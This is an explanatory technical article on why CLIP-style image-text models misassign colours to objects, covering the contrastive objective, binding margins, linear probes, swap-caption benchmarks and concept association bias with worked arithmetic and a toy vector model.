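# Why CLIP-style image-text models attach colours to the wrong objects

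## How CLIP scores an image against a caption

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that together measure how well a caption fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021, and image search and text-to-image generators now rely on it or on models of the same design. CLIP is good at detecting what a picture contains but much worse at detecting which property belongs to which object.

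For a picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere, CLIP gives nearly the same score to the correct caption, "a red cube and a blue sphere", and the incorrect one, "a blue cube and a red sphere". In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that CLIP does barely better than chance on choices of this kind. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP a picture of a lemon beside an eggplant and five possible colours for the lemon, and purple scored highest.

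### Two encoders and one number

A CLIP-style model, or dual encoder, has one network for images and another for text. The image encoder turns a whole picture into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a whole caption into an embedding of the same length. In ViT-B/32, a small and widely used version of CLIP, each embedding has 512 entries. Its image encoder cuts the picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and processes them together, while its text encoder processes the caption's words and word fragments.

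Neither encoder has access to the other's input, so the image embedding is the same for every caption. Any information about the picture that could help judge a caption must already be in those 512 numbers.

CLIP rescales the image and caption vectors to length one and takes their dot product. This equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which used the cosine from ViT-B/32 to grade captions, reports scores generally between roughly 0 and 0.4, and none below zero. Because this range is narrow, a difference of a few hundredths between two captions' scores can be large.

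### The training objective

The encoders learn by matching. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. At each training step the model receives a batch of *N* image-caption pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every caption, which makes an *N* by *N* table. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Training pushes the diagonal up and everything else down, by minimising a contrastive loss that Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out in full:

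$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image *i*, $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption, and *t* is a learned scale factor. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image *i* out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption *i*.

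A batch of three pairs shows how this works. The cosines below are invented but lie in the range that Hessel and colleagues report.

| | "a red cube and a blue sphere" | "a dog on a beach" | "a bowl of lemons" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the cube and sphere | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Picture of the dog | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Picture of the lemons | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

Radford and colleagues started *t* at 1/0.07, or about 14.3. Multiplying the first row by this gives 4.29, 1.43 and 2.14, whose exponentials are 72.7, 4.2 and 8.5. The right caption's share of the total is 72.7/85.4, or 0.85, and its negative logarithm is 0.16. The same calculation gives 0.15 and 0.27 for the other two rows, and 0.19, 0.15 and 0.22 for the three columns. The loss is the average of these six values, 0.19. If all nine cosines were equal, the loss would be log 3, about 1.10.

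The scale factor can rise during training, up to a cap of 100. At 100, the same nine cosines give a loss of about 0.000004, so the model can learn almost nothing more from this batch. Real batches are harder because they are far bigger. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs per batch, which gives each image one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

Some later CLIP-style models use Zhai and colleagues' SigLIP variant, which treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. These models still encode images and captions separately and rank captions by cosine similarity.

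### Prompts as a classifier

CLIP only scores captions against an image, so to get an answer to a question, the user writes each possible answer as a full caption and takes the one with the highest score. Radford and colleagues classified photographs this way by filling in the template "A photo of a {label}." with each class name and choosing the class whose caption had the highest cosine with the image. They call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the task. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes. The template did 1.3 percentage points better there than the bare class name, probably because web images seldom come with one-word captions.

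Yamada and colleagues asked about colour in the same way. They used the prompt "In this picture, the color of the lemon is [mask]" and filled the blank with red, green, yellow, orange or purple. This gives five captions, each with its own cosine similarity to the picture. CLIP "answers purple" when the embedding of the purple caption makes the smallest angle with the embedding of the picture.

### Binding and the binding margin

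An object here is a thing that a caption can name, such as a cube, and an attribute is a property it can have, such as red. Attribute binding means representing which attribute belongs to which object, as well as which attributes and objects are present. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this difference precise with two checklists for a scene. The feature code records whether each feature (red, blue, cube, sphere) occurs anywhere, and the object code records whether each combination (red cube, blue cube and so on) occurs. The scene with the red cube and blue sphere has the same feature code as the scene with the blue cube and red sphere, but a different object code. If these two scenes are the only possibilities and are equally likely, the object code carries one bit of binding information that the feature code lacks.

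A representation that records which concepts are in a scene, but not which ones belong to the same object, is a bag of concepts. Many papers call it a "bag of words", by analogy with text models that count words and ignore their order. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) sets two requirements for binding. A model must score every concept in the scene above every absent concept, and every object in the scene above every absent combination of concepts. A bag of concepts can meet the first requirement but not the second.

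Testing binding requires hard negatives, which are wrong captions or images so close to the right one that telling them apart takes the ability under test. One kind is the swapped caption, which is the correct caption with the attributes of two objects exchanged. "A dog on a beach" is an easy negative for the picture of the cube and sphere, because a list of the picture's contents is enough to rule it out. If a swapped caption joins the batch above and has a cosine of 0.29 with the first picture, the loss for that row rises from 0.0000003 to 0.31 with *t* at 100.

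A hard negative can be a label for a single object instead of a whole swapped caption. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) uses "red cube" as the correct label and includes "yellow cube" and "red sphere" among the wrong ones.

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, gives the quantity that decides a swap test a name, the binding margin:

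$$M = x\cdot\left(y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{swapped}}\right)$$

The margin *M* is the image's similarity to the correct caption minus its similarity to the swapped one, 0.30 − 0.29 = 0.01 in the example. The model gets the item right whenever *M* is above zero, so accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin. If the text encoder ignores which colour goes with which object, the two captions have identical embeddings, *M* is exactly zero and the model can only guess. Guessing between two captions is right 50% of the time. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) uses this baseline for its test of one image against a correct and a swapped caption. With five labels, guessing is right 20% of the time.

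CLIP's text encoder gives correct and swapped captions slightly different embeddings. Lo embedded such captions about two coloured objects with ViT-B/32 and found them 0.237 apart on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Since the image embedding has length one, the margin can't exceed the distance between the two caption embeddings, and it approaches that limit only if the image embedding points nearly along the line that joins them.

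Making the encoder more sensitive to word order would not help by itself, as Lo also observes. "A blue sphere and a red cube" reorders the correct caption and is still true, but "a blue cube and a red sphere" uses the same words and is false. The encoder has to keep the first close to the correct caption and move the second away, and it can only distinguish them by their grammar.

The purple lemon does not fit this scheme. In a swap test, both captions name both objects and both colours, so a bag of concepts should score them about equally and make errors in both directions. The lemon prompt leaves out the eggplant, so its "yellow" and "purple" versions contain different concepts, and a bag of concepts may well score one higher. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the wrong one scores higher because "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, while "purple" accounts for some of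 the eggplant, so "purple lemon" matches more of the picture. This tendency, which they call concept association bias, predicts consistent rather than random errors. The binding margin cannot measure it because the two lemon captions are not swaps of each other.

### Linear probes

Both failures appear when CLIP compares an image with a caption, so they could have more than one cause. The image embedding or the text embedding might lack information about which colour belongs to which object. Or both might contain it, but in forms that the dot product does not match up.

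A linear probe can help to tell these cases apart. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method, which freezes a network, takes a vector *h* from inside it, and trains only a small classifier, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), to predict a label from that vector. To test for binding, Koishigarina and colleagues train a separate probe for each object. The cube's probe receives the embedding of a scene that includes a cube and is trained to predict the cube's colour. If the scene's colours are red and blue and the embedding is a pure bag of concepts, the probe can do no better than chance between the two.

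Radford and colleagues point out that zero-shot classification is a linear classifier on the image embedding, with the embeddings of the captions as its weights. The probe is also a linear classifier, but training fits its weights to labelled examples of the task, so its accuracy shows whether some set of weights can read the cube's colour from the embedding. The similarity score uses the weights that the text encoder supplies, so it can easily do worse, even where binding plays no part. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below that of a linear classifier fully trained on the same image embeddings.

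Within-modality binding is binding information that a probe can recover from image embeddings alone or from text embeddings alone. Cross-modal binding is binding information that affects the similarity score. A model may have within-modality binding without cross-modal binding.

However, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that researchers train the probe separately from the original model, so a good result reveals only a correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a network can also carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. In CLIP, the only later step is the dot product with a caption's embedding. A probe may be able to read the cube's colour from the image embedding, but that colour can affect the choice between two captions only if the captions'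 embeddings differ along the directions that encode it.

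## Tests in which two objects swap colours

Researchers have used both computer-rendered scenes and photographs to test whether CLIP's similarity score reflects binding. Rendered scenes give the cleanest test because the experimenter chooses every shape and colour. Photographs are closer to what people use CLIP for, but a model can pass or fail on them for reasons other than binding. The chance level ranges from 16.7% to 50% across these tests, so their scores are not directly comparable.

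### Coloured shapes

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* tests CLIP on scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, which makes 24 kinds of object. For each image, CLIP chooses among five labels such as "a photo of red cube", so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The benchmark divides the 24 kinds of object into three groups: fourteen for training, two (brown cubes and green cylinders) for validation, and eight, including red cubes and yellow cylinders, for testing generalisation. Every colour and every shape occurs in the training group, so the held-out groups test whether a model can combine familiar colours and shapes in new pairings. When there were two objects in view, fine-tuned CLIP scored 87% on the training group and 0.25% on the generalisation group. CLIP as OpenAI released it was not trained on any of these images, so for that model the groups are just three samples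 of objects.

With one object in the picture, the released model chose the right label for 94.2%, 97.8% and 92.4% of the images in the three groups, so it can recognise these colours and shapes. When it made a mistake in the generalisation group, it usually chose the right shape but the wrong colour.

With two objects of different shapes and colours, CLIP's accuracy fell to 27.0%, 7.2% and 31.4%. Each label still describes a single object, but two of the four wrong labels are now swaps. For a yellow sphere beside a red cube, *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* gives the example choices "yellow sphere", "yellow cube", "red sphere", "blue cube" and "purple cylinder". A model that treated the picture as a perfect bag of concepts would rule out the last two, since nothing in the picture is blue or purple, and score 33% by guessing among the other three. The scores of 27.0% and 31.4% are therefore about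 what one would expect from a bag-of-concepts model that sometimes misses a colour or a shape. CLIP's errors fit this too, since a swapped label gets only one of the two wrong, and only 1.5% of CLIP's wrong answers had both wrong.

The score of 7.2% on the validation group is well below chance. Only two labels are ever correct in that group, so a consistent preference for "green cube" over "brown cube", for example, would be enough to make the score this low. It is unclear why CLIP would have such a preference.

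If the swapped labels cause the drop, CLIP should do much better without them. Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, using similar two-object scenes with cones as a fourth shape. CLIP first chose between the correct label and two wrong ones that were not swaps, such as "gray cylinder" and "brown sphere" for a picture with a yellow cube. It was right for 85.3% of the images in one test set and 69.5% in another. When two swapped labels were added to the choices, accuracy was 21.6% and 34.3% respectively. The extra choices lowered chance accuracy only from 33% to 20%, so most of the drop comes from the swaps.

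Koishigarina and colleagues object to any use of one-object labels for two-object pictures. CLIP learned to find the caption that fits the whole image. "Yellow cube" names a feature of each object, while "yellow sphere" describes only one, so the wrong label may be the better match by that standard. This is close to the explanation that Yamada and colleagues gave for the purple lemon. If it fully explained the errors, CLIP would choose a swapped label nearly every time and score close to zero, but scores of 27% and 31% look more like guessing. The objection is still fair, and tests can easily avoid it by using captions that describe both objects.

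### Full captions, and animals in place of shapes

Koishigarina and colleagues had CLIP choose between the full correct caption and the same caption with the colours swapped. On three sets of rendered images, its accuracy was 0.56, 0.51 and 0.50, where chance is 0.50.

The first set uses CLEVR, which generates scenes of simple shapes on a plain background. The 0.56 is probably noise rather than a faint sign of binding. On the CLEVR images that Koishigarina and colleagues set aside for testing, three sizes of CLIP scored 0.49, 0.54 and 0.58. Those images cover only 19 of the 192 possible combinations of two coloured shapes. The model that scored 0.58 on them scored 0.49 on the much larger training portion, and it had not been trained on either portion.

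The second set, PUG:SPAR, shows two animals in realistic surroundings, rendered with a video game engine. The animal on the left is always blue or textured like grass, and the animal on the right is always red or textured like stone. A classifier trained on these images could therefore give an elephant's colour without binding the colour to the elephant, just by detecting that the scene is one of the blue-and-red ones and that the elephant is on the left.

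Koishigarina and colleagues built the third set, PUG:SPARE, to remove this shortcut. Its 12 animals and eight colours make 3,696 combinations of two differently coloured animals. Each combination appears in both left-right orders, against four backgrounds, and with either animal in front or both at the same distance, giving 88,704 images. A blue elephant is therefore as likely to stand on the right as on the left. The shortcut is mainly a risk with classifiers trained on the images, such as linear probes. It did not help CLIP's own similarity score, whose accuracy was at chance with or without it.

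A harder version of the test gives CLIP every caption in the dataset to choose from. A model that represented each image as a perfect bag of concepts could rule out every caption except the correct one and its swap, so it would be right about half the time. ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model, chose the right caption for 36% of the CLEVR test images but only 6% of the PUG:SPARE ones. This suggests that on PUG:SPARE, CLIP usually gets something wrong besides the pairing, perhaps an animal or a colour.

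### When the colour itself goes unrecognised

This makes the 0.50 score on PUG:SPARE harder to interpret. If a model cannot detect that the elephant is blue, it has to guess between "blue elephant and red lion" and "red elephant and blue lion", however well it binds the colours it does detect. A swap test alone can't show whether a model failed to detect a colour or failed to bind it to the right object.

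Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *CLIP Won't Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why*, deal with this by testing recognition first. They train small CLIP-style models on images of two handwritten digits, with captions such as "small yellow 7 and large blue 4". To test recognition of the second digit's colour, they keep the rest of the caption fixed and vary that one word, as in "small yellow 7 and large red 4". No swap is involved, so a bag of concepts can pass. They then measure binding in three steps:

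1. Drop any attribute that the model recognises with less than 1.1 times chance accuracy.
2. For each remaining attribute, drop the images in which the model fails to recognise it on both digits.
3. On the images that are left, compute how often the correct caption beats the swapped one.

Two hypothetical models can have the same raw swap accuracy but different accuracy after filtering. The first recognises both colours in 60% of the images, always pairs them correctly when it does, and guesses on the rest. Its raw accuracy is 60% plus half of 40%, or 80%. The second recognises both colours in every image but pairs them correctly only 80% of the time, so its raw accuracy is also 80%. After filtering, the first scores 100% and the second still scores 80%, so only the second has a binding problem.

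With eight colours, chance is 12.5%, so the first step lets through any model that recognises colour more than 13.75% of the time. If a model is just above that threshold, many images will pass the second step because of lucky guesses, and the filtered score will still understate the model's binding ability.

Most published CLIP scores were computed without such a filter, but the results on coloured shapes provide a rough substitute. CLIP was right more than 92% of the time when the same shapes and colours appeared alone. It also did well on Pearson and colleagues' two-object scenes when none of the labels swapped the objects' colours. Failed recognition can therefore explain only a small part of the drop on those scenes. It could explain more of the result on PUG:SPARE.

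### Photographs and captions that give themselves away

The best-known swap test on photographs is the attribute part of ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. They used Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 images with labels for the objects and their properties. They chose pairs of objects that were both reasonably large in the image, cropped the image to the smallest box around the two, and used the labels to write one correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. This produced 28,748 test cases covering 117 pairs of attributes. Many pairs include attributes other than colour, such as "gray" and "wood" or "open" and "white". CLIP chose the correct caption 62% of the time, where chance is 50%.

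That is better than CLIP's results on rendered scenes, but some of the wrong captions are easy to reject without the image. For example, Yuksekgonul and colleagues contrast "the crouched cat and the open door" with "the open cat and the crouched door". Swapping colours can also make a caption implausible, as in "the blue jacket and the black sky".

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how well models could do on ARO and similar benchmarks without the image. They took two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates its grammar, and had each choose the caption it rated higher. These models did better than the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks.

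This doesn't show that CLIP itself passes ARO items in this way. CLIP can benefit from an odd caption only if its text encoder places that caption further from images in general, which the comparison doesn't test. But because odd captions can give away the answer, a score somewhat above 50% on ARO is weak evidence of binding. Models can also learn the shortcut. Fine-tuning CLIP on wrong captions, a repair called NegCLIP, raised accuracy much more on the older style of test than on one without these giveaways.

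Hsieh and colleagues built this cleaner test, SugarCrepe, from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They told ChatGPT to rewrite each caption so that it was wrong but still fluent and sensible. They then compared the new captions with the images and removed any that were still true.

The remaining wrong captions could still be slightly less natural than the originals, so the last step balances the pairs. For each pair, Hsieh and colleagues computed how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the correct caption was than the wrong one. They used these two differences to place the pair in a square grid centred on zero. Each cell has a mirror image on the opposite side of the centre, where the advantages are the same size but favour the other caption. If one cell holds 40 pairs and its mirror image holds 25, the procedure keeps 25 from each. Afterwards, the wrong caption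 is as likely as the correct one to have the higher rating, and the two text-only models score between 49% and 50%.

SugarCrepe has 7,512 items of seven kinds. In 666 of them the wrong caption swaps two attributes, and in 246 it swaps two objects. In another 788 it replaces an attribute with one that does not fit the image, which a model can often detect even if it represents only a bag of concepts. The accuracies below, in per cent, are some of those that Hsieh and colleagues report. LAION and DataComp are open projects that trained CLIP models on their own web data.

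| Model | Attribute replaced | Attributes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 80.1 | 64.0 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 79.2 | 62.3 |
| DataComp ViT-L/14 | 84.5 | 66.8 |
| LAION ViT-bigG/14 | 88.1 | 74.9 |
| Plausibility model (text only) | 49.6 | 49.4 |
| People | 99 | 100 |

Every CLIP model in the table does much worse on swaps than on replacements, as expected if the models treat a caption as a bag of concepts. Most models do worse on swapped objects than on swapped attributes, and the best of the 17 reached only 67.5% on swapped objects. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better on swapped attributes, with a correlation above 0.8 across the 17 models. But LAION's ViT-bigG/14, which has 2.5 billion parameters, is still 25 points behind people on swapped attributes.

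It is less clear why CLIP scores 62% to 75% here when it scores around 50% on rendered scenes. It may bind colours to objects a little when the objects are familiar, or the text may still contain some hints. Pearson and colleagues point out that the correct caption can still be the more common one in the training data, and balancing two kinds of rating would not necessarily remove that difference. ChatGPT's rewritten captions also don't always keep the same words, so an item may test slightly more than the swap.

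A later version, SugarCrepe++, adds a second correct caption to each item. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that this caption has the same meaning as the first but different wording, so a model can't succeed just by noticing which words have changed. To pass an item, the model must score the image higher with both correct captions than with the wrong one, and random scores would pass a third of the time.

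### Two images against two captions

ARO and SugarCrepe change only the caption, while Winoground, a 2022 benchmark, also changes the image. Each of its 400 items has two captions made of the same words in a different order, and one image for each caption. The model computes the similarity of all four image-caption pairs. It passes the text part if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, and the image part if each caption scores higher with its own image. The group score is the share of items on which the model passes both parts.

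If the four similarities were random numbers, a model would pass the text part a quarter of the time, and the image part equally often, since each requires getting two separate comparisons right. The model passes both parts only if the two correct pairs have the two highest similarities. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) calculates that this happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings, so chance for the group score is 16.7%.

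CLIP ViT-B/32 has a group score of 7.5% on Winoground. A score so far below chance might suggest that CLIP systematically reverses the captions, but there is a simpler explanation. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the binding margins of the item's two images, and write

$$M_1 = e + d, \qquad M_2 = e - d.$$

Here *e* is the correct caption's average advantage over the two images, and *d* is the first caption's average advantage over the second across the same images. Both margins are positive only if *e* is larger than the absolute value of *d*. If $M_1$ is 0.02 and $M_2$ is −0.01, then *e* is 0.005 and *d* is 0.015, so the model fails the item. If each image were scored separately, as in ARO, it would get one of the two right and score 50%.

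A bag-of-concepts model has an *e* of about zero on a pure swap, so even a slight bias towards one caption makes it fail. Its expected score is therefore close to zero, below the 25% chance level. Scores below chance on this kind of test are expected from a model that does not bind colours to objects, but they are also compatible with a model that binds weakly and has stronger biases towards particular captions or images.

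Winoground measures more than binding, though. Its items cover many kinds of language, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that 400 items are too few to give reliable results for attributes alone. Some items need common sense or knowledge of the world, and others, according to *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, require finding objects that are small or out of focus. A model could fail these items even if its binding were perfect. The images are also hard to compare. The experts who made the benchmark searched a stock photo library separately for each caption, so the two pictures can differ in setting, layout and style as well as in what the captions describe.

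### Newer encoders

The scores above are mostly for models from 2021 to 2023. Some later tests include SigLIP (2023) and its successor, SigLIP 2 (2025). *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that the ViT-B/16 version of SigLIP scores 71.5% on attribute swaps in SugarCrepe and 56.3% on those in the image-to-text part of SugarCrepe++. The SugarCrepe score is higher than any OpenAI model's and a little lower than that of LAION's ViT-bigG/14.

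SigLIP 2 has made clearer progress on ColorSwap, a benchmark of captions with exchanged colours and an image for each caption. Delisle and Perona report these group scores, in per cent:

| Model | ColorSwap | Winoground |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 34.7 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | 44.3 | 14.0 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 39.7 | 15.2 |

All three SigLIP 2 models score well above chance on ColorSwap but still fail more than half of the items. The largest, SO400M, does slightly worse than L/16, so model size alone doesn't explain the gains.

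Delisle and Perona doubt that gains like these reflect binding. In the earlier benchmarks they examined, 97% of pixels differ on average between the two images of a pair. Images that different will have quite different embeddings, and some of the differences may favour the right caption for reasons unrelated to which object has which colour. Their own benchmark, CompoSET, has realistic generated images in which a single edit changes only 8% of pixels on average. It contains 1,776 pairs from 80 scenes and uses the same scoring as Winoground. None of the 22 CLIP-style models they tested scored above chance.

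This is strong evidence that the models miss small changes in busy scenes, but weaker evidence about binding. Only 104 of the pairs swap the colours of two objects. Another 206 change the colour of one object, such as a tin from red to blue, and many of the rest change a count, a material or a pose. A model that represents images and captions as bags of concepts could pass many of those if it detected the change. An overall score at or below chance therefore suggests that the models often fail to detect it. Gurung and colleagues filter out this failure before they measure binding.

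Results on colour alone are also poor for at least one SigLIP 2 model. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports development results for the base version on the colour part of BISCOR-CTRL, another benchmark with two images and two captions per item. The model passed the text part on 17.0% of items and the image part on 5.9%, against 25% by chance for each, and its group score was 2.8%. By the reasoning above, scores this low mean that any advantage the correct pairs have is nearly always smaller than the model's preference for one caption or one image.

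## Colours taken from objects the caption does not mention

When a caption names only one of the two objects in a picture, CLIP tends to give that object the other one's colour, as with the purple lemon. It does this so often that it scores far below chance, which points to a consistent bias. Its errors on swap tests, by contrast, look much like guesses.

### The fruit and vegetable test

Yamada and colleagues built their test from the Natural-Color Dataset, which contains photographs of fruit and vegetables on white backgrounds. They used 13 kinds: banana, brinjal (eggplant), broccoli, carrot, cherry, corn, cucumber, lemon, orange, plum, pomegranate, strawberry and tomato. They made 494 images, each showing two randomly chosen photographs of different kinds side by side. CLIP then had to give the colour of one of the two objects, with the same prompt and the same five colours as for the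 lemon, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

CLIP's accuracy at naming an object's colour was 0.929 with one object in the picture and 0.011 with two. When asked the colour of an eggplant beside a lemon, for example, it answered "yellow". When Yamada and colleagues rescored the two-object answers with the other object's colour as the correct one, accuracy was 0.932, about the same as for a single object. About 6% of the answers were colours that neither object had.

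The two conditions differ in wording as well as in the number of objects. The one-object prompt was about the colour of "the object", while the two-object prompt named the fruit. But naming the lemon can't by itself explain the answer "purple", since the wrong answer nearly always matches the colour of whatever is beside the lemon.

"Orange" is also an awkward choice, because it is both a colour and one of the 13 kinds. When a lemon is beside an orange, the caption "the color of the lemon is orange" names both fruits, so it might score well for reasons unrelated to colour. This can't account for much of the result, because only 12 of the 78 possible pairs include an orange.

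If both objects in a pair have the same colour, such as a tomato and a strawberry, the answer "red" would be right by both measures. CLIP scored only 0.011 on the first measure, so the count must include almost no such pairs.

### The CAB score

Yamada and colleagues measure this tendency, concept association bias (CAB), by combining the two accuracies:

$$\text{CAB} = \frac{A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{right}} + 1}{2}$$

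Here $A_{\text{right}}$ is the share of answers that give the named object's colour, and $A_{\text{other}}$ is the share that give the other object's colour. The score runs from 0 for a model that always gives the named object's colour to 1 for a model that always gives the other object's colour. CLIP's score is (0.932 − 0.011 + 1)/2 = 0.9605, which Yamada and colleagues report as 0.961. Models that process the image and the question together can score much lower, as low as 0.111 for one called OFA. CLIP also scores much lower when an extra network is added on top to combine image and text.

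A score of 0.5 is ambiguous. A model would get it by choosing the two colours in the picture equally often, but also by guessing at random among all five colours, since both accuracies would then be 0.2. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret the score together with the accuracies used to calculate it.

### A toy model of the purple lemon

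In a toy model, vector addition is enough to make "purple lemon" match more of the picture than "yellow lemon" does, as Yamada and colleagues suggest. The model is only an illustration, because its numbers are invented and CLIP's encoders do not literally add up one vector per concept.

Let *L*, *Y*, *E* and *P* be four vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other. *Y* and *P* stand for yellow and purple. *L* stands for everything about a lemon except its colour, and *E* does the same for an eggplant. The word "lemon" has some yellow in it, and the word "eggplant" some purple:

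$$\text{lemon} = 0.8L + 0.6Y, \qquad \text{eggplant} = 0.8E + 0.6P$$

The colour words are simply *Y* and *P*. The picture is the sum of its two objects, and each caption is the sum of its words:

$$\text{picture} = 0.8L + 0.6Y + 0.8E + 0.6P$$
$$\text{yellow lemon} = 0.8L + 1.6Y, \qquad \text{purple lemon} = 0.8L + 0.6Y + P$$

The dot product of the picture with "purple lemon" is 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.6 = 1.6. With "yellow lemon" it is 0.64 + 0.96, which is also 1.6. The captions are therefore tied until CLIP rescales every vector to length one. "Yellow lemon" has length √3.2, or 1.79, because its two doses of yellow point in the same direction. "Purple lemon" has length √2, or 1.41, as does the picture. Dividing by the lengths gives

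$$\cos(\text{purple lemon}) = \frac{1.6}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.80, \qquad \cos(\text{yellow lemon}) = \frac{1.6}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{3.2}} = 0.63.$$

So the correct caption loses because it repeats itself. The same arithmetic gives the other results below.

| Picture | Caption | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon alone | "yellow lemon" | 0.89 |
| Lemon alone | "purple lemon" | 0.71 |
| Lemon and eggplant | "purple lemon" | 0.80 |
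| Lemon and eggplant | "yellow lemon" | 0.63 |
| Lemon and eggplant | "red lemon" | 0.50 |
| Lemon and eggplant | "lemon eggplant" | 1.00 |
| Lemon and eggplant | "yellow lemon and purple eggplant" | 0.89 |
| Lemon and eggplant | "purple lemon and yellow eggplant" | 0.89 |

The toy model gets the colour of a single lemon right, as CLIP does. It also scores the captions equally when they name both objects and both colours, as in a swap test.

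The caption "lemon eggplant" matches the picture perfectly, whereas "purple" is only a partial substitute for "eggplant". When Yamada and colleagues added the names of the fruits and vegetables to the five colours as possible answers, CLIP tended to complete "the color of the lemon is" with an object name instead of a colour.

The size of purple's advantage depends on how much yellow the word "lemon" contains. Call this amount *a*, so that "lemon" is $\sqrt{1-a^2}\,L + aY$. If yellow and purple are equally strong in the picture, the two dot products are always equal and only the lengths differ. "Purple lemon" has length √2 and "yellow lemon" has length √(2 + 2*a*), so

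$$\frac{\cos(\text{purple lemon})}{\cos(\text{yellow lemon})} = \sqrt{1+a}.$$

With *a* at 0.6, purple's score is 26% higher than yellow's. At 0.2 it is only 10% higher, and at zero the captions tie.

The tie at zero may explain why CLIP's answers on the coloured shapes seemed mostly random, even though those labels also named only one of two objects. Cubes and spheres have no usual colour, so for a red cube beside a yellow sphere, the toy model gives "red cube", "yellow cube" and "red sphere" the same score.

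### Fruit in the wrong colours

If the bias comes from the link between lemons and yellow, it should disappear when the lemon is some other colour. In the toy model, a red lemon beside a green eggplant is 0.8*L* + 0.6*R* + 0.8*E* + 0.6*G*, where *R* and *G* stand for red and green. The word "lemon" still contains yellow, but the picture has no yellow to match it. "Red lemon" and "green lemon" both have a dot product of 0.64 + 0.6 = 1.24 with the picture and a cosine of 0.62, so the model can do no better than chance at choosing between them.

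To test this on CLIP, Yamada and colleagues made the UNnatural-Color Dataset. They used Stable Diffusion 2.0, a text-to-image generator, to produce fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, and removed the bad images by hand. CLIP named the colour of a single object correctly about 80% of the time. With two objects, it gave the right colour for 43.6% of the images and the other object's colour for 51.7%, so 95.3% of its answers were one of the two colours in the picture. These rates give a CAB score of 0.54, close to the 0.5 of an even split.

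Accuracy rose from 1% to 44% when the colours became strange, which is good evidence for the proposed mechanism because image models usually do better on ordinary pictures. If CLIP were merely unable to tell which colour belonged to which object, its accuracy should have been near chance on both sets. Yamada and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they recoloured the original photographs, so the image generator is probably not responsible.

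Fathi and colleagues repeated the comparison with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a larger CLIP model from an open project. They used 1,500 samples based on Yamada and colleagues' natural-colour images. For the unnatural colours, they generated images of single fruits with another text-to-image model, DALL-E 3, and wrote a program to combine them into 669 two-object scenes. Their captions mentioned the second object without naming it, as in "a red strawberry and another object".

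On natural colours, this model gave the right colour 11.2% of the time and the other object's colour 86.7% of the time, for a CAB score of 0.878. Mentioning "another object" did not remove the bias. This is expected in the toy model, because the phrase adds the same thing to every caption and no information about eggplants.

On unnatural colours, however, OpenCLIP gave the right colour 61.9% of the time and the other object's colour 36.1% of the time, for a score of 0.371. A pure bag-of-concepts model would not favour the right colour, so this larger model may bind colours to fruit to some extent. Alternatively, some fruits may have appeared in certain false colours more often than in others. If the images included many purple bananas and few orange ones, a general preference for the caption "purple banana" would raise accuracy without any binding.

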